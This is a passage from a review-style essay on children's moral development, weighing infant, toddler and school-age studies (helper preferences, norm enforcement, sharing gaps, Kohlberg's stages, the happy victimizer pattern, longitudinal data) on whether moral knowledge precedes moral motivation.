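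*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) revises an exploratory analysis. The paper originally reported that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the helper, or the puppet that pushed up, than infants who hadn't (53.29% against 49.21%). Defenders could have cited this result, because infants who habituate have presumably taken in the show. But the researchers had coded the social condition as 1 and the control condition as 0, and in a model of this kind the coefficient for habituation describes only the condition coded 0. The apparent effect therefore came from infants who had watched an object being pushed. Across both conditions, habituation had no significant effect. The Bayes factor was 1.73, meaning that the data were 1.73 times as likely if habituation made no difference as if it did, which is very weak evidence either way. The correction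 does not change the study's conclusions.

Defenders of the original claim point out that ManyBabies showed infants a video, whereas the infants in the 2007 study saw live puppets. Babies do learn less from screens in many tasks, but one of the defenders' own studies weakens this objection. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested infants at home over Zoom with recorded puppet shows. A puppet dropped its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. The 11-month-olds looked more at the helper. If that reflects a preference, infants of this age can form one from a video. Younger infants may still need a live show, or the ball scene may be easier to follow than the hill scene.

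Woo and colleagues also argue that the literature covers many scenarios besides the hill. Infants have preferred puppets or people who comfort, protect or share fairly, and a meta-analysis that includes the failed replications still finds an overall preference for the prosocial character. This is a better reply, because ManyBabies tested only one scenario and provides little evidence about the others. But a meta-analysis is affected by the faults of the studies in it, and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. When a large preregistered experiment disagrees with a pool of small ones, the large one deserves more trust. Nobody has yet run a study as large as ManyBabies using the ball scenario.

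Looking is also a more ambiguous measure than reaching. A baby may look longer at a puppet because she likes it, because it puzzles her or because it did something more interesting. The preference is fragile too. In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues had a puppet act one way four times and then the opposite way once. Infants looked more at the mostly helpful puppet in one of the planned analyses but not in the others, and they didn't seem surprised by the change. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. A preschooler, by contrast, can think of her brother as nice even though he once hit her. Since everyone lapses sometimes, an 11-month-old's evaluation can't be much use for dealing with actual people if a single lapse erases it.

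The replication removes the best-known evidence that moral knowledge and motivation start out together in infancy, but it doesn't show that they start out apart. An infant who chooses at random may not have understood the scene, may have understood it and not cared, or may care in a way that her choice of puppet doesn't reveal. Even a perfect replication would have shown only that infants like helpers, which they could do without thinking that hinderers did anything wrong.

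### Protesting when others do wrong

Three-year-olds complain, so it's easier to tell what bothers them than it is with infants, who can only look or reach. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple new games. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In the comparison scenes, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages objected, corrected the puppet or tried to teach it more often when it was playing wrongly, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

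The children had learned the game's rule only a few minutes earlier and already wanted the puppet to follow it, so in this case they learned the rule and became motivated by it at nearly the same time. But the rule was arbitrary and breaking it hurt no one, so a child could insist on it without any idea of harm or fairness.

Amrisha Vaish, Manuela Missana and Tomasello added a victim in *Three-Year-Old Children Intervene in Third-Party Moral Transgressions* (2011). A child and two puppets each made a picture or a clay sculpture, and then one puppet left the room. The other puppet destroyed the absent puppet's work. In the control condition, it acted similarly but didn't damage anything of the absent puppet's. Children protested more when the puppet destroyed the absent puppet's work. They were also more likely to tell on the culprit and to be kind to the owner when the owner came back.

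The child's kindness to the owner matters because a wish to see rules kept would explain only her protest. But she may have protested because tearing up pictures isn't allowed, and comforted the owner because the owner had lost something. If so, she has both a rule and concern for others, and the experiment can't show whether she has connected them.

In *Young Children Enforce Social Norms Selectively Depending on the Violator's Group Affiliation* (2012), Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had three-year-olds watch members of their own group and outsiders break rules. When someone played a game wrongly, the children objected only if that person belonged to their own group, but they objected to harm equally whoever did it. This behavior reflects something like the moral/conventional distinction, since the children let outsiders play by other rules but not wreck people's things. A child who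 only wanted to see rules kept, whatever the rules were about, should have excused outsiders in both cases or in neither. So the motive for protesting seems to depend on what the child thinks the rule is for. The children may instead have learned only how far each rule extends, if parents teach "no breaking things" as a rule for everybody and the rules of a game as applying to those playing. But knowing which rules apply to strangers is a good part of knowing what morality is.

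Three-year-olds will also enforce rules that don't exist. Schmidt and colleagues found in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) that children who had watched an adult do something once, with no hint that this was the right way, sometimes objected when a puppet did it differently. Some of the apparent moral indignation at this age is probably the same insistence on doing things properly, so we can't treat protests about harm as moral motivation without a comparison like the one between insiders and outsiders.

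In nearly all of these protests, the child gave up nothing by speaking out. In *Costly Third-Party Punishment in Young Children* (2015), Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Warneken tested whether children would intervene when they had something to lose. Five- and six-year-olds could accept or block a division of sweets between two absent children, and some had to give up sweets of their own to block it. Six-year-olds blocked unfair divisions more often than fair ones, and did so even when they had to give up sweets, though less often than when they didn't. Five-year-olds blocked unfair divisions no more often than fair ones. So when the child has to give something up, the age at which she acts against unfairness rises from about three to about six, which is close to the age at which children start to follow the sharing rule themselves.

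### What children say they should share, and what they share

Smith and colleagues measured children's judgements, predictions and gifts in stickers, so the size of the gap between what children endorse and what they do is easy to see. The figures came from three groups of children. At a science museum in Boston, 58 children made a real choice about sharing with a child who would come later, then said what another child should have shared with them. Another 44 said what they should give and guessed what another child had given. In a second study, 59 children predicted what they would give if they had the chance.

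| Average number of stickers, out of four | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I should give" | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "Another child should give me" | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| "Another child did give me" (a guess) | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| "I would give" | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Actually gave | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |

The youngest children gave away half a sticker on average, and of the 58 children with a real choice, 24 gave nothing. The three- and four-year-olds guessed that the other child had given them nearly three out of four stickers, so they weren't keeping theirs because they expected everyone else to. Their guesses may be wishful thinking, because they were about stickers the children hoped to get. Among the three- and four-year-olds, 70% gave less than they said another child should give, compared with 58% at five and six and 24% at seven and eight.

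The samples were small, with only 11 three- and four-year-olds making a real choice and only 11 seven- and eight-year-olds making a prediction. The test of whether the gap between "should" and "did" shrinks with age also fell short of significance (p = 0.11), although the gap was clear in both younger groups and absent in the oldest. But Smith and colleagues describe earlier work across several cultures that found a similar pattern. Children as young as three usually divided things equally between two dolls but kept more for themselves when they were one of the recipients.

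Children may know the norm even earlier. Hamlin cites experiments in which toddlers in the middle of their second year expect an adult to divide things equally between two others, provided both have done their share of the work. Toddlers could expect this without judging that it ought to happen. But together, these studies suggest that children become familiar with equal division well before they say it is right, and that it takes several more years before they will give up something of their own to achieve it.

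### Why the younger children keep more

Smith and colleagues used two games to test the obvious explanation, weak self-control, and found little evidence for it. Scores on the sun-and-"night" game rose with age, and children with higher scores shared slightly more (a correlation of 0.26), but the scores barely predicted sharing once the researchers took age into account. In the other game, children had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Performance there had no relation to sharing, but the children averaged nearly 11 points out of 12, so the game was too easy to distinguish between them.

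These games may also measure the wrong kind of control. They require a child to stop herself from saying or doing something, but a child can keep her stickers by doing nothing. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest a task in which the selfish choice requires action, such as grabbing from a common pile.

The children's predictions are stronger evidence. The gap between what three- and four-year-olds said they should give and what they gave was 1.26 stickers, and the gap between what they said they should give and what they predicted they would give was about two thirds as large. At every age, predictions were somewhat higher than actual gifts, which leaves room for some last-minute weakness, although none of these differences was significant and the predictions and gifts came from different children. People can also foresee their own weakness, as a smoker does when he says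 he will probably have a cigarette tonight. It would be surprising if many four-year-olds had that much insight into themselves, but the predictions can't rule it out.

In *Impulse Control and Underlying Functions of the Left DLPFC* (2012), Nikolaus Steinbeis, Boris Bernhardt and Tania Singer make the best-known case that younger children know what is right but lack the self-control to do it when they are tempted to be selfish. They had schoolchildren divide rewards in two games. In the first, the recipient had to accept any offer. In the second, the recipient could refuse, which left both children with nothing. The older the children were, the more they raised their offers in the second game compared with the first. Impulse control and the associated activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) accounted for this change with age. The DLPFC is a region towards the front of the brain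 that helps people control their impulses, and it matures late.

That conclusion doesn't follow from what they measured. A child who offers more only because the other child might refuse is protecting her own share. The researchers report that changes in how much children cared about others didn't explain the effect. So the study shows that self-control helps children avoid losing their own share by offering too little. Whether it also helps them give when the recipient can't refuse is a separate question.

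Steinbeis took up that question in *Taxing Behavioral Control Diminishes Sharing and Costly Punishment in Childhood* (2018). Six- to nine-year-olds who had just done a task that taxed their self-control shared less than children who hadn't had to exert themselves. This is more relevant than the earlier result because Steinbeis manipulated self-control directly. But the sample was modest, and the idea that self-control runs down with use has done badly in large replications with adults. The children were also old enough to want to share. Self-control probably helps a seven-year-old act on a norm she has come to care about, but it doesn't explain why a four-year-old has no plan to share.

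Smith and colleagues argue that children give the norm more weight as they get older, and they cite the reasons children gave as support. After choosing how many stickers to give away, only 20% of the three- and four-year-olds whose answers could be classified mentioned fairness or kindness. The rest talked about what they wanted. At seven and eight, 81% mentioned fairness or kindness. When asked what they themselves *should* give, 90% of the youngest children did too, so they knew the reason but didn't apply it when they had to give up stickers. In the researchers' statistical model, the shift in reasons fully accounted for the effect of age on sharing.

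The model is less informative than it looks because the children's reasons may do little more than describe their choices again. Reasons and the amounts given were almost perfectly associated, with a standardised coefficient of 0.96. A child who has just kept all her stickers will naturally say she wanted them, and one who has given two away will say it was fair. Smith and colleagues accept that children might make up their reasons after choosing. To show that a norm influences older children more, researchers would have to change the norm and see whether older children's giving changes more than younger children's.

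McAuliffe, Nichola Raihani and Yarrow Dunham did roughly that in *Children Are Sensitive to Norms of Giving* (2017). They presented four- to nine-year-olds with a norm of giving away either a fifth or four fifths of what they had. Some children heard it as a fact about what other children give, and others as an adult's view of what they should give. This difference in framing had no effect. Younger children were more likely to go along with the selfish norm, as if they took it as permission. Older children responded more to the generous norm, but few of them gave more than half. So older children do seem to be more influenced by a norm that requires sacrifice, as Smith and colleagues suppose. They also seem to have an idea of equality by then that an adult can't easily talk them out of.

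Another possibility is that the norm itself changes, so that "should" doesn't mean quite the same thing to a four-year-old as to an eight-year-old. The average answers barely changed with age, which counts against this. But when the youngest children explained why another child should share with them, 57% of the classifiable answers were about somebody's desires. One child said that the other should give three because they were hers and she wanted to keep some. A child who reasons like that may be using "should" partly to say what she would like. If so, three- and four-year-olds understand the norm somewhat less well than the Boston experiment suggests, and the gap between their knowledge and their motivation is smaller.

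Older children could also give more to look good, particularly in this experiment, where the experimenter could see every choice. Smith and colleagues reply that sharing increases with age even when children choose in private or when the experimenter covers her eyes. Concern for reputation may well contribute to the increase, but it can't fully explain it.

In *Preschoolers' Resource Allocations Align with Their Normative Judgments* (2018), however, Markus Paulus, who also led the Munich study of infants, and his colleagues report that what preschoolers gave was in line with what they said one should give. This is compatible with the Boston results if one study concerns who gets more and the other concerns how much children give. A child may give more to the person she thinks should get more, while giving everyone less than she says she should. Her judgement would then guide her choice without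 fully determining it, and it would be wrong to say that preschoolers know the norm but have no motivation to follow it. Even in Boston, the three- and four-year-olds gave something on average, and the five- and six-year-olds gave more than twice as much. The sharing experiments fit better with a weak motive that grows than with one that is missing until age seven.

### When local norms begin to steer giving

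Societies have different norms, so if giving depends on how much weight children attach to a norm, children in different societies should start to differ at about the age when that weight increases. Bailey House and colleagues found this in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior Across Diverse Societies* (2013), which studied 326 children and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. When children had to give something up to be generous, their generosity declined in all six societies as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, and children in each began to behave more like the adults in their own society. When children could be generous without giving anything up, their generosity rose steadily with age and hardly varied between societies.

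The early decline in giving is hard to reconcile with the view that children steadily become more moral. A four-year-old may give more than a six-year-old because she doesn't fully understand what she is giving up. If so, some early generosity could disappear as children come to understand their own interests, and their later generosity would have a different basis.

House and colleagues tested the role of norms more directly in eight societies in *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development* (2020). Adults' giving followed what other people in their society judged to be right. The researchers also introduced children to new norms and measured how much these changed their choices. Responsiveness to the new norms grew with age in much the same way in every society. It grew in middle childhood, when societies also began to differ in how much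 children would give up for others.

This could explain why the change in sharing comes late. The Boston children had known the equality norm for years, and at around seven they may have become more responsive to norms in general. If so, motivation lags behind knowledge because children can state norms before they are ready to follow them when that means giving something up. Both could still come from shared experience, since children may learn the norm from the same lessons sooner than they acquire the motive.

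A child who follows whatever norm an adult has just announced may care about fairness, or she may want to do what people around her do, as the three-year-olds did when the puppet got the game wrong. The older children in McAuliffe's experiment who stopped at half, even when the norm was to give more, were probably not only conforming. But two children who each give away half their stickers may have different motives. One may think that keeping more would be unfair to the recipient, while the other may think that half is what people are supposed to give. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to ask children why an act is wrong and how they think someone would feel after doing it.

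## Interviews with children: moral judgement and expected feelings

In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children in Geneva about two boys who broke cups. One boy pushed open a door and knocked over fifteen cups he didn't know were behind it. The other broke a single cup while climbing up to get jam he wasn't supposed to have. When Piaget asked which boy was naughtier, many of the younger children chose the one who had broken fifteen. By nine or ten, most chose the one who had been after the jam.

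Piaget thought that young children treat rules as fixed commands from adults and judge an act by whether it breaks a rule and how much damage it does. He thought that through playing and arguing with children their own age, they come to see rules as agreements that people make for a reason, and start to judge acts by the intention behind them.

### One dilemma, six kinds of reason

Lawrence Kohlberg expanded Piaget's two moralities into six stages, using harder stories and older children. In his best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a chemist is charging ten times what it costs him to make a drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the chemist won't lower it or let him pay later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. He scored the children's reasons rather than their choice, so a child could reach any stage with either answer.

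| Stage | A reason to steal the drug | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He'll get into trouble if he lets her die | He'll go to prison |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | He needs her, and she'd do it for him | She may die anyway, and he'd be locked up for nothing |
| 3. Being good in others' eyes | A good husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
| 4. Law and duty | He took on a duty to her when he married | Nobody would be safe if people broke the law whenever they had a good reason |
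| 5. Rights and social contract | Property law was never meant to cost someone her life | People agreed on the law, and one man can't suspend it by himself |
| 6. Universal principle | Anyone who didn't know which of the three people he was would put her life first | Other patients may need the drug as badly, and their lives count as much as hers |

Most children under about nine gave reasons from the first two stages, and most adults gave reasons from the third and fourth. On Kohlberg's account, a six-year-old who says that Heinz would go to prison doesn't yet have a properly moral concept, and the motive she mentions isn't moral either. As she gets older, her concepts and motives change together, because a reason that convinces her is also a reason for her to act. Kohlberg expected people at higher stages to act on their judgements more consistently, partly because they are more likely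 to conclude that they are personally responsible for acting.

Piaget also refused to treat motivation as a separate subject. In *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon*, Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008) point to lectures where he compared the will to seeing past a misleading appearance. A child learns that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured into a taller glass, although it looks like more. Similarly, a child who badly wants the swing learns to weigh that wish against values she will still hold tomorrow. If Piaget and Kohlberg were right, moral knowledge and moral motivation would develop at about the same time, and it would be hard to have one without the other.

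But Kohlberg may have underestimated young children because of how he questioned them. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, point out that a child can take "What should he do?" as a request for practical advice. A child who says that Heinz should stay out of prison may be saying what would be best for Heinz, and could still know that some acts are wrong even when nobody punishes them.

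### Turiel's questions about rules and authority

Elliot Turiel, who founded social domain theory, asked about simpler acts. In his kind of interview, a child hears about someone who hits another child, and about someone who breaks a custom, such as calling a teacher by her first name. The interviewer asks the same questions about both:

- Is it all right to do that?
- Would it be all right if there were no rule against it?
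- Would it be all right if the teacher said that children could do it?
- Would it be all right at another school, or in another country?

A child who makes the moral/conventional distinction says that hitting would be wrong in all these cases, and usually adds that it hurts. She thinks using first names would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

Children can distinguish moral from conventional breaches by three or four. In *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments* (2012), Judith Smetana and colleagues studied how this ability begins by interviewing 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year. At the first interview, the children already made this distinction on most of the questions, but only the older ones made it when asked how much punishment each breach deserved. Over the year, the children became clearer that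 moral breaches would be wrong whatever an authority said.

These results are hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's timetable. His dilemmas set several considerations against each other, and a child may know that stealing is wrong without being able to weigh property against a life. She may not learn to settle such conflicts until adolescence, but she has some of the concepts involved before she starts school.

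It isn't entirely clear what the questions measure. A four-year-old could have learned to tell hitting from bad manners by noticing that adults react to them differently. Adults don't always pass either. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a sailor. Many more accepted the whipping on a ship three hundred years ago than on a modern one, although it presumably hurt just as much. So the questions don't separate harm from custom as cleanly as domain theorists once hoped. They are still much better evidence of understanding than reciting a rule, because a child who had only memorised "no hitting" wouldn't know what to say about a school that allowed it.

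Domain theorists think children work out that hitting is wrong from what happens to the victim, but learn about customs mainly from being told. Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, report that the psychologist William Arsenio gives emotion a larger role. He thinks children learn which emotions usually follow which events, and that this knowledge may help them form principles of fairness and care as well as guide what they do. If so, the same experience, such as seeing a playmate cry, could teach a child both the concept and the motive. But the interviews show only what children have learned, not how they learned it. A child who answers every question correctly might have learned from seeing a playmate cry or from a picture book. Her answers also don't show whether she cares, which is why researchers have put the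 same questions to violent offenders.

### How well judgement predicts conduct

If judging and caring developed together as Kohlberg thought, people who reasoned better should also behave better. Augusto Blasi reviewed some 75 studies in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), and about three quarters of them found a statistically significant link between moral reasoning and behaviour. The link was clearest for delinquency and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found little support for the idea that people at Kohlberg's highest stages are better at resisting social pressure when they have to act. Because he counted significant results, his total doesn't show how strong the link was.

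Carmen Villegas de Posada and Elvia Vargas-Trujillo combined a larger set of studies in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (2015) and again found an overall association between moral development and action. The size of the association depends on the kind of conduct. For delinquency, the correlation across 72 studies is about -0.34, so reasoning accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation. This may overstate the influence of reasoning on conduct, because a boy who has been in trouble with the police has had reason to find excuses, and doing so may have made his reasoning worse. Malti and Krettenauer describe the general relation between moral reasoning and behaviour as weak.

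Some studies also count children's answers about hypothetical situations as conduct. *Association between moral cognition, moral emotion and prosocial behavior* (Shang and Su, 2020) describes an experiment in which children heard about a child on the way to a birthday party who sees someone fall over. Stopping to help would mean missing the party and the cake. Children with more advanced moral reasoning were more likely to favour helping. But they didn't have to give up a party themselves, so their choice was another judgement about a story.

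Measuring moral motivation does not appear to predict conduct much better than measuring moral judgement. Blasi suggested that people act on their judgements when being moral is important to their idea of who they are. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined the results of 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22. They conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do. Conduct is hard to predict from any single measure, partly because whether someone returns a wallet also depends on how much is in it and who is watching. We can therefore learn little from the weak correlation between judgement and conduct about whether children acquire moral knowledge before moral motivation.

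### The happy victimizer pattern

Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian tried to measure moral concepts and moral motivation separately in *Children's Understanding of Moral Emotions* (1988). They asked children whether an act was wrong and how the person who did it would feel.

*Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the procedure. Children aged four, six and eight heard about a child who was tempted to take another child's sweets or chestnuts while the owner was away. The interviewer asked whether the child in the story was allowed to take them, to check that the child being interviewed knew the rule. In one version the child in the story resisted, and in the other the child took them. The interviewer then asked how the child in the story felt. She never used the word "stealing", which might have suggested an answer.

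Among the four-year-olds, 74% said that the wrongdoer felt good, compared with 40% of the six-year-olds and 10% of the eight-year-olds. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian illustrate these figures with a story about a child who pushes another off a swing. According to Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, however, only the stories about taking things were told to all three age groups. The swing story came from a second experiment with four- and five-year-olds, which varied how serious the act was and whether the wrongdoer gained anything beyond annoying the other child.

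A third experiment compared a child who hurt someone on purpose with one who did so by accident and with a bystander. Young children expected the bystander to feel sad for the victim, so they knew that people can be sad about someone else's pain, but they didn't expect this of the person who had wanted to cause it. They seem to have judged how a wrongdoer would feel entirely by whether he got what he wanted.

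The researchers also told the children about two thieves who had each taken a friend's toy car, one happy to have it and the other sorry. Keller, Lourenço and colleagues (2003) report in *The multifaceted phenomenon of ‘happy victimizers’* that children thought the thief who was sorry was less bad than the happy one. So a child who expects a thief to be happy may still think worse of him for being happy.

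### Knowledge first, motivation later

Nunner-Winkler later developed a two-step theory of moral development. In the first step, children learn moral rules and the reasons for them, which nearly all have done by the age of four or five. In the second, they come to feel bound by the rules, which takes several more years. Until then, a child knows that stealing is wrong much as she knows that Paris is in France. The theory breaks with the classical models of Piaget and Kohlberg, which supposed that children build up morality in a single process. Nunner-Winkler explicitly rejects that view in *Prozesse moralischen Lernens und Entlernens* (2009).

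The argument for the second step is that people feel guilty about breaking a rule if it matters to them, so someone who expects to feel fine afterwards presumably doesn't care about the rule. A child asked how a thief feels will draw on how she would feel herself. If she says "happy", the rule against stealing must not matter much to her.

If this is right, moral knowledge comes several years before moral motivation, which counts against joint timing, though not against shared experience. The ages also match those in the sharing experiments fairly well.

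A motivational reading of these answers assumes that a child answers from her own feelings, but she may be answering from what she believes about how thieves feel. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian object to being called supporters of a purely motivational explanation, since in 1988 they discussed their results mostly in terms of how children understand emotions and desires. They think a limited understanding of emotion could produce the pattern of answers and also affect what children do in a real conflict.

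### What else could explain the answers

Four-year-olds have only recently understood that people's feelings depend on what they want. Nicola Yuill and colleagues found that three-year-olds often judge how someone feels by whether the outcome is good or bad in itself. By four, children consistently say that someone who gets what he wants is happy, even if what he wanted was nasty. If three-year-olds therefore expect a successful bully to feel bad, then on the two-step theory, anyone who took these answers as a measure of motivation would have to say that children care about morality at three, stop at four and start again at seven. It's much more likely that four-year-olds have learned that feelings depend on desires and are applying this too widely.

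Many children also don't understand until seven or eight that a person can have two opposite feelings about the same thing. A boy who has just stolen chocolate, for example, may be pleased about the chocolate and ashamed of himself. So Arsenio and Kramer (1992) asked children repeatedly whether the wrongdoer might feel anything else. According to a review by Krettenauer and colleagues, 66% of the six-year-olds and 88% of the eight-year-olds then mentioned an opposite feeling. Most of the four-year-olds still said the wrongdoer was simply happy, even after the interviewer pointed out how sad the victim was. Six-year-olds' first answers are therefore a poor guide to what they think. Four-year-olds do expect the wrongdoer to feel only happy, though this may be because they don't yet understand mixed feelings.

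Bryan Sokol, who co-wrote the review, offers a third explanation. He thinks a child has to understand that people can choose whether to act on a desire before she expects them to blame themselves for doing so. He found that children who expected the wrongdoer to have mixed feelings tended to do well on separate tests of understanding that two people can interpret the same thing differently. Michaela Gummerum and colleagues found that the pattern was also related to impulse control and to the ability to imagine what might have happened instead. These abilities all improve with age, so the correlations don't show which one matters, though they do mean that the shift between ages four and eight coincides with a lot of other learning about minds.

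Keller and colleagues asked children first how a wrongdoer felt, and then how they would feel if they had done the same thing themselves. They interviewed 64 children in Lisbon and 59 in Berlin, half of them about five or six years old and half eight or nine. The children heard about one child who steals a chocolate bar from a jacket, and another who promises to play table tennis but stays in to watch television. In 97% of their answers, they said that the act was wrong. Across both age groups, 48% expected the wrongdoer to feel bad, but 76% expected to feel bad themselves.

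Chinese children showed the difference even more strongly in an earlier study by Monika Keller's group. Their predictions about the wrongdoer's feelings didn't change with age in the expected way, but from age five they said they would feel bad themselves. An older child may say that a thief is happy because she thinks thieves are like that, and she may be glad that she isn't like them.

Younger children still show the pattern, since more than half of them expected to feel good themselves. Children may also predict bad feelings more often for themselves because they want to make a good impression, and a child may well guess what the adult hopes to hear.

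Keller and colleagues then asked whether it was right for the wrongdoer to feel as he did.

| Percentage of answers | Lisbon, 5–6 | Berlin, 5–6 | Lisbon, 8–9 | Berlin, 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He feels good, and that's right | 39 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| He feels good, and that's not right | 33 | 61 | 38 | 38 |
| He feels bad, and that's right | 23 | 26 | 59 | 54 |
| He feels bad, and that's not right | 5 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

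None of the younger children in Berlin thought that the wrongdoer was right to be happy, so they were predicting his feelings while disapproving of them. Many of the younger children in Lisbon said that he was right, but the interviewers often had to rephrase this question for them, and a five-year-old might take "right" to mean "correct". Every child in Lisbon also called the wrongdoer a bad person. A child can disapprove of someone else without being willing to give up the chocolate herself, so these answers don't prove that the children had moral motivation. But they do show that when a child says the wrongdoer feels happy, we learn little about her own moral motivation.

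The most direct evidence against a late start for moral motivation comes from younger children's behaviour. In *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (2016), Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello staged mishaps, varying whether someone was harmed and whether the child or somebody else seemed to have caused the mishap. Three-year-olds tried hardest to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. Two-year-olds did more to repair it whenever someone was harmed, whoever was responsible. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite the experiment as evidence of guilt in two-year-olds, but sympathy alone could explain what the two-year-olds did. By three, children do seem to have something that works like guilt.

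That is at least four years before most children predict that a wrongdoer will feel guilty. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian accept that children have complex emotions long before they understand them. A three-year-old can apparently feel bad about what she has done without understanding that a thief in a story might feel the same. So the two-step theory can't be right if it means that children have no moral motivation until seven. It could still be right that the motive is weak in early childhood and that rules only later bind children when they have something to lose by following them.

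### Do expected feelings predict conduct?

Malti and Krettenauer tried to choose between the explanations by combining 42 studies with 8,009 participants aged 4 to 20. They reasoned that if the answers reflect only how well children understand emotions, they should be unrelated to behaviour. If the answers reflect a moral motive that all children eventually acquire, they should be related to behaviour in childhood but no longer by adolescence. If they reflect lasting differences between people, the relation should be about as strong at every age.

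Participants who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved somewhat better. The correlation was 0.13 for prosocial behaviour (13 studies) and 0.19 for antisocial behaviour (37 studies), equivalent to differences of 0.26 and 0.39 standard deviations. These effects are real but small. Expected feelings accounted for less than 2% of the variation in prosocial behaviour and less than 4% in antisocial behaviour. The strength of the relation did not vary with age, so Malti and Krettenauer favour the view that the answers reflect lasting differences in people's dispositions.

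The result makes a purely cognitive explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a child who is better at anticipating feelings might also get into fewer fights. It is weaker evidence against the two-step theory than it seems, because Nunner-Winkler doesn't claim that everyone completes the second step. If some people never come to care much about moral rules, expected feelings should still predict behaviour in adolescence. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite the meta-analysis as support for treating the answers as a sign of moral motivation at all ages.

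The results depended on how researchers asked the question. For antisocial behaviour, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations when participants said how they themselves would feel, and 0.26 when they said how a character in a story would feel. If children said they would feel bad only to please the interviewer, their answers about themselves should have predicted their behaviour less well than answers about a character. Answers about how bad the person would feel also predicted behaviour better than answers about only whether the person would feel good or bad.

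Scores that took account of participants' moral reasons as well as their expected feelings predicted behaviour no better than scores for how strong the feelings would be. For prosocial behaviour they did worse, with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations compared with 0.50 for strength of feeling. This fits the idea that expected feelings carry some information about motivation that reasons don't, though the comparison included few studies of prosocial behaviour.

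### Following the same children to 23

Most of those studies tested each person only once. LOGIC, a study in Munich, followed people from preschool into adulthood. It began with 232 children born in 1980 and 1981.

In the childhood interviews, researchers told each child about a character who gave in to temptation, for example by stealing or refusing to share. They made sure the child knew the rule and then asked how the character felt. A child scored a point for each story in which she gave a moral reason and said the character felt bad. At 18 and 23, participants heard about more adult temptations, such as keeping a poor old woman's wallet or taking credit for a colleague's invention. They said what they would do, why, and how they would feel, and the researchers rated the strength of their moral motivation from all these answers.

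Moral motivation was moderately stable in early adulthood, with a correlation of 0.36 between scores at ages 18 and 23. The correlation between ages 9 and 18 was -0.21, so children who expected more moral feelings at 9 tended to score slightly lower at 18.

The change of measure may have caused some of this, since at 9 the children were predicting somebody else's feelings and at 18 they were mostly choosing what to do themselves. But it can't explain everything, because Krettenauer, Asendorpf and Nunner-Winkler, in *Moral emotion attributions and personality traits as long-term predictors of antisocial conduct*, note that scores were also very unstable from ages 5–7 to age 11, when the method stayed the same.

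Nunner-Winkler and Sodian suggest that children's answers may differ because some come to understand people sooner than others, while adolescents' answers depend more on what they value. This is plausible, but it poses a problem for the two-step theory. If a 7-year-old says "sad" rather than "happy" mainly because she came to understand people sooner, then the drop from 74% to 10% is largely a change in understanding, and is little evidence of when children begin to care.

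The participants' conduct fits this reading. Krettenauer and colleagues had data on 143 participants' antisocial behaviour at age 23, ranging from fare-dodging to criminal charges. The answers participants had given at 5 to 7 and at 11 about how wrongdoers feel didn't predict this behaviour. Their answers at 18 did, even after the researchers controlled for how aggressive they had been as small children and how conscientious and agreeable they were. More aggressive children were more likely to drop out of the study, which may have hidden a weak link between the early answers and later behaviour.

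In the short term, the early answers were somewhat related to behaviour. Seven-year-olds who expected wrongdoers to feel good were more ruthless in a laboratory sharing task, provided they weren't also shy. A child's answers may therefore reflect something about her motives at the time without predicting much about her as an adult. Even at 23, when the participants had known the rules for nearly twenty years, 18% had low moral motivation by the researchers' standard, down from 26% at 18.

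### Adolescents and adults who expect to feel good

*Happy-Victimizing in Adolescence and Adulthood* (Heinrichs, Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a German survey in which the happy victimizer pattern was more common among ninth-graders than fourth-graders. If the pattern were only a stage, it should be rare after childhood. Students imagined that they had promised to hold a bicycle for a buyer who had bargained down the price, and that someone else then offered the full amount. About 9% of fourth-graders said that they would sell it to the second buyer and feel good about the money, compared with 27% of ninth-graders. In a second story, about a lost purse, the figures were 9% and 12%.

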